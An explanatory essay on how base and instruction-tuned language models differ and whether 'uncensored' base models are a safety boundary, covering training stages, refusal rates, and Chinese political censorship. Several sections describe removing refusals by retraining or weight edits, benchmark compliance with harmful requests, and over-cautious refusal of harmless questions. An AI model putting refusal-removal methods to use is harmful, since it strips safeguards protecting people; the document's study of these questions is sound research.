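# Is the line between base and instruction-tuned language models a safety boundary?

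## How a text-completion model becomes an assistant

A large language model is a computer program that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Developers build the models behind chatbots in two broad steps. They first train a network on an enormous body of text until it predicts well, which produces a base model. They then train the base model further on requests and good replies, so that it answers questions, follows directions and usually declines some requests as harmful. This second step is called post-training, and it produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind that almost everyone who has used a chatbot has used.

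Some developers also publish their base models. People often call these "uncensored", reasoning that a model nobody has taught to refuse will answer anything. If that is right, the line between base and tuned models is a safety boundary, and a base model is more dangerous to release than its tuned version. Whether it is right depends on what each stage of training changes.

### Predicting the next token

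Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a base model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text of *T* tokens:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The equation is the chain rule of probability and holds for any way of assigning probabilities to texts. The model has to learn the terms on the right. In training, it gets a passage and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the passage is "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.01 gets a penalty of about 4.6, while one that gives it 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions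 of numbers that make it up, to shrink the penalty. Doing well at this over trillions of tokens requires a good deal of geography, grammar, chemistry and programming, so the model acquires knowledge that nobody set out to teach it. To write, the model draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

Nothing in this procedure marks a question as something to answer. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) describes prompting Ministral-3-8B-Base, a small base model from the French company Mistral, with "List three causes of World War I." The model produced text resembling a homework-help website, with user names and ID numbers, timestamps from 2013, a heading for answers and an invitation to add one, but it named no causes. The prompt does appear on pages like this, so the output is a reasonable prediction.

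The difference between a base model and a tuned one is easiest to see when both get the same prompt. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* compared two models' responses to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, produced more requests like it, asking for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution for a six-year-old. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further, answered the request, beginning with "People went to the moon".

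The base model may still have been able to explain the moon landing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation starts with "George W. Bush", which is correct, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. The model had learned the fact, but it had not learned to stop after stating it.

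A few-shot prompt can also help. The user writes a few questions with their answers and puts the real question last, so that an answer is the natural continuation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, reports that human raters preferred InstructGPT's output to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a good few-shot prompt, so part of the gap came from how GPT-3 was prompted.

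### The stages of training

Unlike most leading developers, the Allen Institute for AI makes its training data public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data used at every training stage for a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, so readers can look up which stage introduces refusals.

**Pretraining** is the long stage in which the model learns to predict the next token. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages, academic PDFs and code repositories.

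**Mid-training** continues the same prediction task on selected data. *ReMiT* (2026) describes a shift from general web text towards code, science and worked reasoning, while the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the parameters, falls to nearly zero. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to a reported OpenAI job description from mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it still has no standard definition. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, of which about 6% were instruction data and about 8% were reasoning traces, so even a model released as "base" may have been trained on many requests paired with replies. Further training on long documents completes the base model.

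Post-training comes next, and Lambert divides it into three methods.

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on demonstrations, each of which pairs a request with a reply worth imitating. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text it predicts is now an assistant's answer. For InstructGPT, hired contractors wrote demonstrations, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts. Olmo 3 Instruct, the family's general chat model, used 2.15 million, and other language models generated many of the replies. Refusal training begins at this stage, with demonstrations that pair a harmful request with a reply that declines it. Ettinger and colleagues list roughly 110,000 of the 2.15 million prompts under safety, about 5%.

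**Preference training** works from comparisons. Someone, or some other model, looks at two or more replies to a prompt and picks the better. In the InstructGPT recipe, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine replies at a time, and used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which gives a prompt *x* and reply *y* a score *r(x, y)*. For each pair with a preferred reply *y_w* and a less preferred one *y_l*, the quantity to minimise is

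$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where σ squeezes the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred reply well above the other. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

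Here π is the model in training, π_SFT is the supervised model it started from, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps π close to π_SFT. Olmo 3 is trained directly on pairs of replies, without a reward model, using a method called direct preference optimisation. Either method can train refusals again after the supervised stage, because the better of two replies to a harmful request may be the one that declines. About 27,000 of the 260,000 prompts in Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data, or 10%, are safety prompts.

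**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards**, the newest of the three, replaces the judge with a check wherever one exists, such as whether an answer matches the correct one or code passes its tests. The last stage of Olmo 3 Instruct's training used about 172,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, precise instruction-following and general chat, with no safety category.

Safety scores mostly rise when the training data includes safety examples. On the combined safety benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 89.5 after supervised fine-tuning, 89.9 after preference training and 87.6 at the end, so supervised examples accounted for nearly all of its safety performance. Supervised fine-tuning started from the family's reasoning model, which had already trained on safety examples. One exception is the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, whose safety score rose from 68.8 to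 83.6 when the developers extended its reinforcement learning, again with no safety category in the prompts. The chat data may have included some harmful requests, or training on other tasks may change how a model responds to such requests, in which case "refusal training" is not clearly separate from other training.

Post-training also takes far less computing than pretraining. InstructGPT's largest reinforcement-learning run used 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Proportions like these can make the superficial alignment hypothesis seem plausible. It holds that post-training mainly changes a model's manner and leaves its knowledge alone.

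### The chat template

A tuned model is still a next-token predictor. Its predictions become a conversation partly through training and partly through formatting called the chat template. Before a user's message reaches the model, software adds a marker and a label before it and another marker after it. The markers show where the turn begins and ends, and the label gives the speaker's role (user, assistant, or "system" for the developer's standing instructions). The software then opens an assistant turn and leaves it empty. The most likely continuation is an assistant's reply followed by the marker that ends the turn, at which point the software stops generating. This prevents the rambling in the Llama example.

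The markers are usually special tokens that occur nowhere in ordinary text, and a base model may have no use for them. When Ettinger and colleagues added them to mid-training data, the resulting base model kept producing them unprompted. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the stray markers broke the software that extracts the answers, not because the model had lost its ability to do arithmetic. With a template written in ordinary words, the score fell only to 46.02. The team therefore separated messages with blank lines during mid-training and introduced the special tokens only in supervised fine-tuning.

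The chat template complicates comparisons between base and instruct models. The University of New Mexico team ran Ministral's base version on the bare prompt and its instruct version with the template applied, which is the normal way to run each. The two models therefore received slightly different text. If one refuses and the other doesn't, the cause could be the training, the template, or both.

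### Hosted access and open weights

A developer can let people use a model without giving them a copy. According to Fortune (2022), OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the company's computers and get text back. A developer can also publish a model's weights, which are its parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run this open-weight model privately and train it further. Fully open releases such as Olmo 3 also include the training data and intermediate versions of the model.

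Ouyang and colleagues write that a company hosting its own model can restrict what customers use it for, watch for misuse, cut off people who misuse it, and limit how fast anyone can generate text. Once the weights are public, limiting harmful uses becomes hard without regulation. They add that hosting also reduces transparency and concentrates power in whoever runs the service.

How developers release models does not consistently follow the split between base and tuned. GPT-3 was a base model that outsiders could use only through a hosted service. Olmo 3 can be downloaded in both forms. Alibaba released the weights of its tuned Qwen 3 32B but not those of the base model it was built from.

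### Following instructions before refusing them

InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions before it was trained to refuse any. During training, contractors were told to put helpfulness first when a request looked potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues write that they allowed the model to produce harmful or dishonest output on request and planned to explore refusals in later versions. They say that following harmful instructions is perhaps their models' greatest limitation.

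In toxicity tests, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. This advantage disappeared without the instruction, and when told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The training had made the model more responsive to requests for both respectful and toxic text, and the InstructGPT paper warns that making models better at following instructions "also makes them easier to misuse". This evidence comes from very old models and concerns offensive language, which is very different from expert help with a weapon. But the same reasoning applies there, because someone with bad intentions wants a model that follows instructions, and a base model is not especially good at that.

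Developers train some models to follow instructions but not to refuse. They call these helpful-only models and use them for testing. A helpful-only model is instruction-tuned, but it may well be more useful to a wrongdoer than the base model it came from.

### What "uncensored" runs together

"Uncensored" can mean at least three different things when applied to a language model, although the word suggests a finished document that someone has or hasn't redacted.

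One is the model's capability, meaning what it knows and can do when someone prompts or trains it to do its best. Pretraining and mid-training supply most of this. A model that knows little about a subject will answer questions about it poorly, however well it follows instructions. But a rambling first answer doesn't always mean the model lacks knowledge, as GPT-3's results with few-shot prompts showed.

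Another is the model's willingness, which is the probability that it tries to fulfil a request put to it in a given way. The way the request is put matters because the same model can behave differently with and without a template. A model can also respond without either refusing or complying. If the homework-site prompt had asked for something dangerous, a page of user names and timestamps would have been neither a refusal nor an attempt to help.

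Who can alter a model depends on how it is released, not on how it was trained. The company that hosts a model decides whether its refusals stay, but anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can train the refusals away.

In 2022, GPT-3 and InstructGPT had much the same knowledge and were available through the same API. But InstructGPT, the tuned model, followed more of users' requests, including harmful ones.

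## Which models count as base models, and which as uncensored

Nobody disputed that GPT-3 was a base model. OpenAI trained it on web pages, books and Wikipedia, and released it. Newer models are harder to classify. Supervised fine-tuning is also next-token prediction, so only the training text and its order distinguish a tuned model from a base model.

Suppose one developer mixes a million requests and good replies into the last part of pretraining, while another finishes pretraining and then fine-tunes on the same million examples. Both models have learned from the same text by the same method. The fine-tuned model will probably behave more like an assistant because its examples weren't mixed with other text, but that is a difference of degree. The developers would still label the first model "base" and the second "instruct" when they published them.

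### What goes into a base model now

Alibaba's Qwen family comes close to this example. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) says the developers put "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining, as they had with earlier Qwen models, to make the model better at following instructions. They also used earlier Qwen models to filter out poor text and write new text for pretraining.

The next two generations went further in using models to prepare pretraining data. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), two tuned models, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, wrote pretraining text on mathematics, code and general knowledge, while other tuned Qwen2 models scored documents for quality and sorted them by subject. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that one model extracted text from PDF-like documents and Qwen2.5 then cleaned it up, which added trillions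 of tokens. A Qwen3 base model has therefore been trained partly on text that earlier Qwen models wrote or rewrote.

Some of those predecessors had learned to refuse requests. Qwen2's instruct models were fine-tuned on more than 500,000 examples, some of which covered safety. Refusals could have ended up in the text these models wrote for Qwen2.5, but probably few did, because a model asked for algebra problems is unlikely to refuse. Qwen2.5 would pick up an assistant's tone and layout from that text much more easily.

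Google did the opposite with its Gemma models and removed text from the pretraining data. *Gemma* (2024) describes using simple rules and trained classifiers to filter out harmful or low-quality content. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports reusing these filters to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the filtering should make harmful output less likely from both the pretrained and the fine-tuned models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) shows that Google still filters for unsafe utterances. Gemma base models have therefore been through a safety measure, even though they have had no refusal training.

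Not every developer does this. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), a survey of safety methods, reports that Meta chose not to filter unsafe content comprehensively out of Llama 2's pretraining data. One argument for leaving such text in is that a model may need to have seen biased text to recognise it. Neither the Llama 2 nor the Gemma 2 base models have had post-training, but their developers filtered unsafe content from the pretraining data to different degrees, and the word "uncensored" seems to refer to that difference.

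Developers can also add assistant text without meaning to. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted its answers, including its refusals, all over the web. Gemma 4's pretraining data runs to January 2025, so it covers more than two years of these posts. A developer who leaves out every instruction dataset could still train on a lot of chatbot conversation by using recent web pages.

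The non-profit group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, a public collection of text from 2020, and Meta trained the first LLaMA on text from before ChatGPT. Neither could have learned to behave like an assistant from ChatGPT transcripts. Both still refuse some harmful requests, so those transcripts can't be the only reason that base models refuse.

### Trinity Large and its "true" base model

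Raschka remarks in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a survey of new releases, that many companies now share only their fine-tuned models. Arcee AI, a small American developer, also shares base models. On 27 January 2026 it began releasing Trinity Large, a model with about 400 billion parameters, in three versions from one training run. Preview is a chat model with light post-training. Base is the model at the end of pretraining, after 17 trillion tokens. TrueBase is a copy saved earlier, after 10 trillion tokens.

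Arcee AI says in its announcement, *Trinity Large*, that most "base" releases contain some instruction data and that TrueBase has none. According to the company's documentation for the model, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, it saved this copy before it began lowering the learning rate, and the model has had no reinforcement learning, chat formatting or training on very long documents. The company also warns there that TrueBase is not aligned for safety, helpfulness or conversational tone.

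Arcee's training data contains more instruction-like text than the model's name suggests. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that DatologyAI, which assembled the data, generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for a pool of 20 trillion. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens are rewritten web documents, some in a more instructive tone and some turned into question-and-answer pairs.

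How much of this did TrueBase see? Training ran in three phases, in the proportions 13:4:3. The first phase of a 17-trillion-token run would then be

$$17\times\frac{13}{13+4+3}\approx 11 \text{ trillion tokens,}$$

so the 10-trillion mark falls inside it. Arcee's announcement gives the first phase as exactly 10 trillion. On either account TrueBase missed the later phases, which is where developers typically bring in instruction data, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. But the rewritten text was probably there from the start, because Sirovatka and colleagues describe all three phases as the same mixture with more mathematics and code towards the end. If DatologyAI spread the synthetic text evenly, about 4 trillion of TrueBase's 10 trillion tokens came from a language model.

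Arcee evidently doesn't count a web page rewritten as questions and answers as instruction data. That is a reasonable use of the term, since nobody wrote those pages to teach the model to be an assistant. But the pages do teach it to follow a question with an answer. The small Ministral base model failed to do this when it produced a homework website instead of the causes of the First World War. TrueBase is unusually free of assistant training for a recent model of its size. Pythia is much weaker, but it is still the better choice for someone who wants a model of text that people wrote.

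### The attempt to turn gpt-oss-20b back into a base model

OpenAI released two post-trained open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Within two weeks Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published gpt-oss-20b-base, a version of the smaller model altered to continue text. Morris reasoned that most of what the model had learned in pretraining was still in its weights, so a small amount of further training on ordinary web documents might restore its pretrained behaviour.

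It largely did, as VentureBeat (2025) reported. The altered model no longer works through a problem step by step before answering. It writes ordinary-looking text, including some that OpenAI's version would refuse to write. It also reproduced passages word for word from three of the six books Morris tried.

Some critics objected that this is not a base model, and Morris partly agreed. He said he had not recovered the original weights, but claimed to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", meaning that the new model assigns text roughly the same probabilities as the original base model would. One sign of the error is that the altered model sometimes still behaves like a polite chatbot when a prompt looks like a conversation between a human and an assistant. Another is that it can still do reasoning tasks in the original chat template, though less well.

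OpenAI released gpt-oss only in its tuned form, so people outside the company can't compare the recreated base model with the original. Critics of gpt-oss also suspected that OpenAI had trained it heavily on synthetic text. If they were right, the recreated model, which was pushed towards ordinary web pages, may not resemble the original.

The most workable rule is to classify models by training history. Qwen2's base models count as base models because their developer had not begun post-training, though anyone who tests them should keep the instruction data in mind. TrueBase also counts. Morris's model does not, because it is a tuned model retrained to continue text, and it kept some effects of post-training. It therefore provides only indirect evidence about base models.

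### Four meanings of "uncensored"

"Uncensored" is harder to define than "base", because people use it for at least four different properties.

A model counts as never trained to refuse if its developer did not deliberately use examples or rewards that teach it to decline requests. Such a model may still refuse, because a developer can teach refusals by accident when training on another chatbot's conversations.

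Alternatively, the model may not refuse in practice. The evidence for this is a test, and the result applies only to the requests and format tested. A low refusal rate (the share of requests a model declines) doesn't imply a high compliance rate (the share of harmful requests it tries to fulfil), because some outputs neither refuse nor help.

People also use "uncensored" for a model that learned to refuse and then had its refusals removed, by further training or by a direct edit to its weights. An ordinary base model can't be uncensored in this sense because it has no refusal training to undo.

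Finally, "uncensored" can mean that the developer withheld nothing from the training data. This is the sense closest to ordinary censorship, which keeps information from readers. Hardly any language model meets it literally, because developers routinely discard duplicates, spam and unreadable pages. A more useful test is whether they removed text for being harmful. Llama 2 mostly passes this test, while Gemma 2 fails it. Filters that target dangerous knowledge, such as details of weapons, are a stricter form of this removal.

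A model can easily have filtered training data without refusals, or the reverse. If someone removed the refusals from a tuned Gemma 2 model, it would attempt more requests, but it could still draw only on what it had learned from the filtered data and later training. Llama 2's chat model is an example of the reverse, because Meta trained it to refuse but had not comprehensively filtered its data.

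### How the word moved from tuned models to base models

The label "uncensored" spread in 2023, when hobbyists and small companies began fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA. Many of them trained on conversations copied from ChatGPT, which included refusals, so their models learned to refuse too. Some developers then deleted the refusals from the data and trained again from the base model. They called the resulting models "uncensored", although these models had never learned to refuse. WizardLM-Uncensored, from May 2023, was an early example.

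From 2024, developers could also take a finished chat model that had been refusing some requests and edit its weights to suppress an internal signal associated with refusing. The two kinds of model are much the same for a user, because both are assistants that follow instructions and seldom refuse.

By August 2025, people were also calling text-completion models "uncensored". VentureBeat described Morris's model as giving "more uncensored" responses, and described base models as having no built-in guardrails or refusal behaviour. This usage causes confusion because the expectation that an uncensored model will answer anything comes from the 2023 models, which were instruction-tuned and good at answering. A base model that nobody has trained to refuse shares part of their training history, but lacks the instruction tuning that made them useful.

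### Political censorship in Chinese models

With Chinese models, "censored" has its ordinary sense of political censorship. Chinese regulations require public chatbots to respect official limits on political subjects, and a company can enforce these limits in several ways. It can filter out answers on its website, which leaves the downloadable weights unaffected. It can train the model, after pretraining, to deflect certain questions. Or it can remove or rewrite the relevant text before pretraining. Only the last method would put the censorship into the base model.

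In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on politically sensitive subjects. The new model's answers don't show whether DeepSeek-R1 already had the knowledge and its original post-training had suppressed it, or whether Perplexity's training supplied some of it.

Properly testing a base model would require comparing it with its tuned version on the same events, in Chinese and in English, and in a format that suits the base model. For example, a tester could supply the opening of an encyclopedia article on the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and check whether the continuation gets the facts right. A direct question is a poorer test, since a base model may ramble for reasons unrelated to politics.

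Qwen's base models may inherit some political censorship from its tuned models. When tuned models write, score and sort the text for the next base model, any political caution they have could affect its training data. The effect may be limited, though. *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes training data in 119 languages, and a large multilingual corpus will contain many accounts of these events from outside China. A Chinese model can't be assumed to be free of political censorship just because it is a base model, but whether it has inherited any will remain uncertain until someone compares the two versions directly.

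### Following instructions and refusing are separate lessons

OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions before teaching it to refuse any. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how much refusal examples change a model trained this way. They first examined popular open models whose developers had trained them on general instructions with little thought to safety, and found them highly unsafe. Many answered malicious requests, often convincingly.

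For a controlled test, the researchers fine-tuned three base models, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, each on 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They then repeated the training with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples mixed in. To make these, they had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, mostly refusals, to questions that people had written to provoke bad behaviour from a chatbot.

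The models trained on Alpaca alone followed harmful instructions along with harmless ones. Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made their responses substantially less harmful and hardly changed their ability. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.16 without safety examples and 77.13 with 500, as Bianchi and colleagues report in their appendix. The larger LLaMA and Falcon showed the same pattern.

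More safety data also made the model too cautious. The researchers asked 50 harmless questions that merely look dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave over-cautious responses to more than half of these questions, having partly learned to react to alarming words.

These are small models from 2023, and the harm scores came from automated graders, one of which the team had trained on people's ratings of chatbot conversations. The scores reflect how bad a response looks and are weak evidence of whether it would help someone do damage. The team also tested only direct requests, without tricks for getting round refusals. These limitations don't weaken the main result that the same base model, trained to follow the same instructions, became much safer or stayed unsafe depending on a small part of the data.

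The study also gives examples of unplanned refusals. Vicuna, a chat model trained on ShareGPT, a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, had picked up some of ChatGPT's refusals. MPT-7b-chat, trained partly on conversations in which the assistant dodges harmful questions, often dodged them too, replying that it didn't understand and asking the user to rephrase. Such replies don't help the user, but a count of standard refusal phrases could miss them.

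Newer models still differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested four publicly downloadable instruction-tuned models on two sets of such requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with 69% of the requests in AdvBench and 78% of those in MaliciousInstruct. The other three models, from Meta, Google and Alibaba, complied with between 3% and 25%. All four are official releases from established companies, and nobody had removed their refusals.

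The Mistral figures may slightly overstate real help. The grader, another language model, counted a response as compliant even if it addressed the request only indirectly, for example by offering vague alternatives. But it scored all four models, so this leniency is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Mistral's base model can be trained to refuse most of the same requests. Kim and Kim fine-tuned it on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, and in their main comparison the resulting models complied with between 0% and 6% of the requests. But the training again made the models over-cautious. A version trained on conventional refusals, with an apology followed by a reason, properly answered only about half of a set of harmless but alarming-looking questions, while Mistral's own tuned model answered 84% to 96% of them. Mistral may have preferred a model that rarely refuses harmless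 requests, but it has not published enough about its training for outsiders to know.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim changed only the base models' prompt, starting it with instructions to be helpful and avoid harmful content, followed by five examples, some of them refusals. With this prompt, the Mistral base model complied with at most 4% of the harmful requests, while Mistral's instruction-tuned version had complied with around 70% without it. The comparison favors the base model, since a wrongdoer would never write such a prompt. But it shows that a base model can refuse almost all harmful requests without refusal training, and that a tuned model can comply with most of them.

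### Eight models against the four meanings

The table sets eight models against the four meanings. "Unclear" means that the developer's account, or the testing described above, doesn't settle the matter.

| Model | Kind | Never trained to refuse | Rarely refuses in practice | Refusals removed later | Harmful text left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Base | Yes | Depends on the prompt | No | Mostly |
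| Gemma 2 9B | Base | Yes | Depends on the prompt | No | No |
| Qwen2 | Base, with instruction data | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Trinity-Large-TrueBase | Base, with much synthetic text | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| gpt-oss-20b-base | Tuned, then retrained on web text | No | Refuses less than the original | Yes | Unclear |
| LLaMA 7B trained on Alpaca | Instruction-tuned | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
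| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Instruction-tuned | Unclear | Mostly | No | Unclear |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | Instruction-tuned | No | No | No | No |

A base model is uncensored in the sense that nobody has deliberately trained it to refuse. This needs checking when the developer included instructions and replies in the pretraining data, as Alibaba did with Qwen2, because some of the replies may have been refusals. The developer may also have filtered the pretraining data, in which case the base model is not uncensored in the sense of having been trained on everything. Its tuned version starts from the same data.

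Most people want an uncensored model to answer whatever they ask, and a base model won't necessarily do that. The two models in the table with the clearest record of answering harmful requests, LLaMA 7B trained on Alpaca and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, are both instruction-tuned.

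## Why base models sometimes refuse

Kim and Kim got a base model to refuse nearly all harmful requests by showing it a few refusals first. In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested three base models and found that they often refuse without such help. Researchers had commonly assumed that they wouldn't refuse at all. For example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of how chat models refuse published earlier that year, states that "base models do not refuse harmful requests".

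### Refusal rates in base models

Kissane and colleagues tested the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Each prompt presented the request as a user's turn in a dialogue and ended with a label for the assistant's reply, which the model then wrote. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random. Kissane and colleagues later acknowledged that Qi and colleagues had already measured refusals in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B.

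Some readers doubted that these were pure base models, and one suggested trying Pythia, whose training data is public. One author then tested Pythia 12B, which refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. When the author added an introduction describing a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", Pythia refused 100% of the harmful requests, although many of the refusals were claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

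Newer base models refuse too. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) tested Olmo-3-7B on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that use similar language. The base model refused 56% of the unsafe requests and 5.5% of the safe ones. For example, it refused in all eight attempts when asked how to commit a massacre, but in none of eight when asked how to kill a Python process (stop a program).

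*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates for three more models. The table shows these rates on two sets of harmful requests, BeaverTails and HarmBench, and on the harmless part of XSTest. It also shows how many HarmBench replies an automated judge considered harmful.

| Model | BeaverTails, refused | HarmBench, refused | HarmBench, judged harmful | Harmless XSTest, refused |
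|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 55% | 48% | 0.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35% | 61% | 33% | 5.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 36% | 42% | 0.8% |

The Mistral row probably doesn't describe a base model. Yu and colleagues call all three models "pretrained-only", but they also write that they used Mistral's instruction-tuned version because the base model did not reliably follow the instruction format, and they label its HarmBench results that way in the appendix. The BeaverTails figures are also uncertain, because the test is described in the appendix as using 50 requests, but the exact figures for Llama and Qwen, 48.04% and 35.15%, are not possible shares of 50. These two base models clearly refuse many requests, but Llama refuses more than Qwen on BeaverTails and less on HarmBench.

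### Where a base model could have learned to refuse

Nobody deliberately trained Pythia or LLaMA 1 to refuse, so the behaviour must come from their pretraining text. They may have learned it from ordinary writing in which people refuse each other. Forum members refuse to help a stranger with a burglary, shop assistants in novels turn customers away, and advice columnists decline to take sides. A model that predicts such text well will learn that a request for help with a crime often meets a refusal.

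LLaMA 1 is the best evidence that base models can refuse without having been trained on a chatbot's refusals. Its web data predates ChatGPT, and the rest of its training data, such as books and code, makes up less than 10% and is unlikely to contain such refusals. Kissane and colleagues found that it still refused about half of the harmful requests they tested. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long, moralising explanations.

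That rules out ChatGPT transcripts as a necessary cause, but the training data may still have included other examples of machines refusing, such as HAL 9000's "I'm sorry, Dave," which people had been quoting for decades. A reader searched Pythia's training data for one of its refusals and found no examples of it, which suggests that the model assembled the refusal from more general patterns rather than copying it.

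Chatbot transcripts in the training data probably do matter for models trained later. Kissane and colleagues found that many refusals from Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 looked surprisingly like a chat model's. Olmo's reply to the question about a massacre began "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", which sounds more like a chatbot than a forum member. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from Olmo's pretraining and mid-training data, each with a paragraph that opens with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". Few people would begin a paragraph with "As an AI", though the other two phrases are common in human writing.

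Experiments that change the pretraining text give more direct evidence that base models can learn safe behaviour from it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes adding passages of reflection on safety to the pretraining data. Without these passages, attempts to get harmful text from the base model succeeded 9.89% of the time. Two versions of the method cut this to 2.92% and 1.01% before any fine-tuning. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a user's request and explains why. A base model trained on enough of these dialogues has had refusal training, even without any post-training.

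A less obvious explanation is filtering, which can raise the proportion of refusals in the training data without adding any. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus contains 100 replies to harmful requests, of which 20 refuse and 80 help. If a filter deletes 60 of the helpful replies, refusals rise from a fifth of the total to a half. This only works if the filter spares the refusals, and a crude filter might delete the whole conversation, refusal included, because the request is alarming.

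A commenter on the post by Kissane and colleagues suggested that Gemma 2 refuses mainly because Google filtered its training data for safety, then withdrew the comment after considering LLaMA 1. LLaMA 1 refuses often even though, as far as is publicly known, Meta did not filter its data this way. Filtering may still make refusals more common or more fluent in recent models. Testing this would require training two models on the same corpus, one with the filter and one without, and comparing their refusals.

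### How the prompt suggests a speaker

None of this explains why Pythia's refusal rate rose from 13% to 100% when only the prompt changed. The likely reason is that a base model's prediction depends on who seems to be writing, and the prompt's introduction made it much clearer that the next speaker was a polite AI assistant.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting a speech or a forum post well requires some grasp of the person behind it. When the prompt is a dialogue between a user and an assistant, a helpful character's reply is then the likely continuation. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the related term "alignment prior" for the distribution of good and bad behaviours that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it as a particular character.

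The idea can be written as a sum over possible speakers *s*:

$$P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_s P(s\mid\text{prompt})\times P(\text{refusal}\mid s)$$

Each speaker's contribution is the probability that they speak next times the probability that they would refuse. The table gives an example with three possible continuations of a harmful request. All the numbers are invented, but chosen so that the total for the bare prompt matches Pythia's 13%.

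| Who or what comes next | Probability, bare prompt | Probability, with one line describing a polite assistant | Chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite assistant | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| A forum member | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| More questions, with no reply | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 |

For the bare prompt, the chance of refusal is

$$0.10\times0.90+0.40\times0.10+0.50\times0=0.13$$

With the added line, it is

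$$0.95\times0.90+0.04\times0.10+0.01\times0\approx0.86$$

The last column is the same in both calculations. The assistant is no more likely to refuse than before, but the reply is now much more likely to come from an assistant, which raises the total. A line suggesting a less scrupulous speaker would lower the total, also by changing who is likely to be replying.

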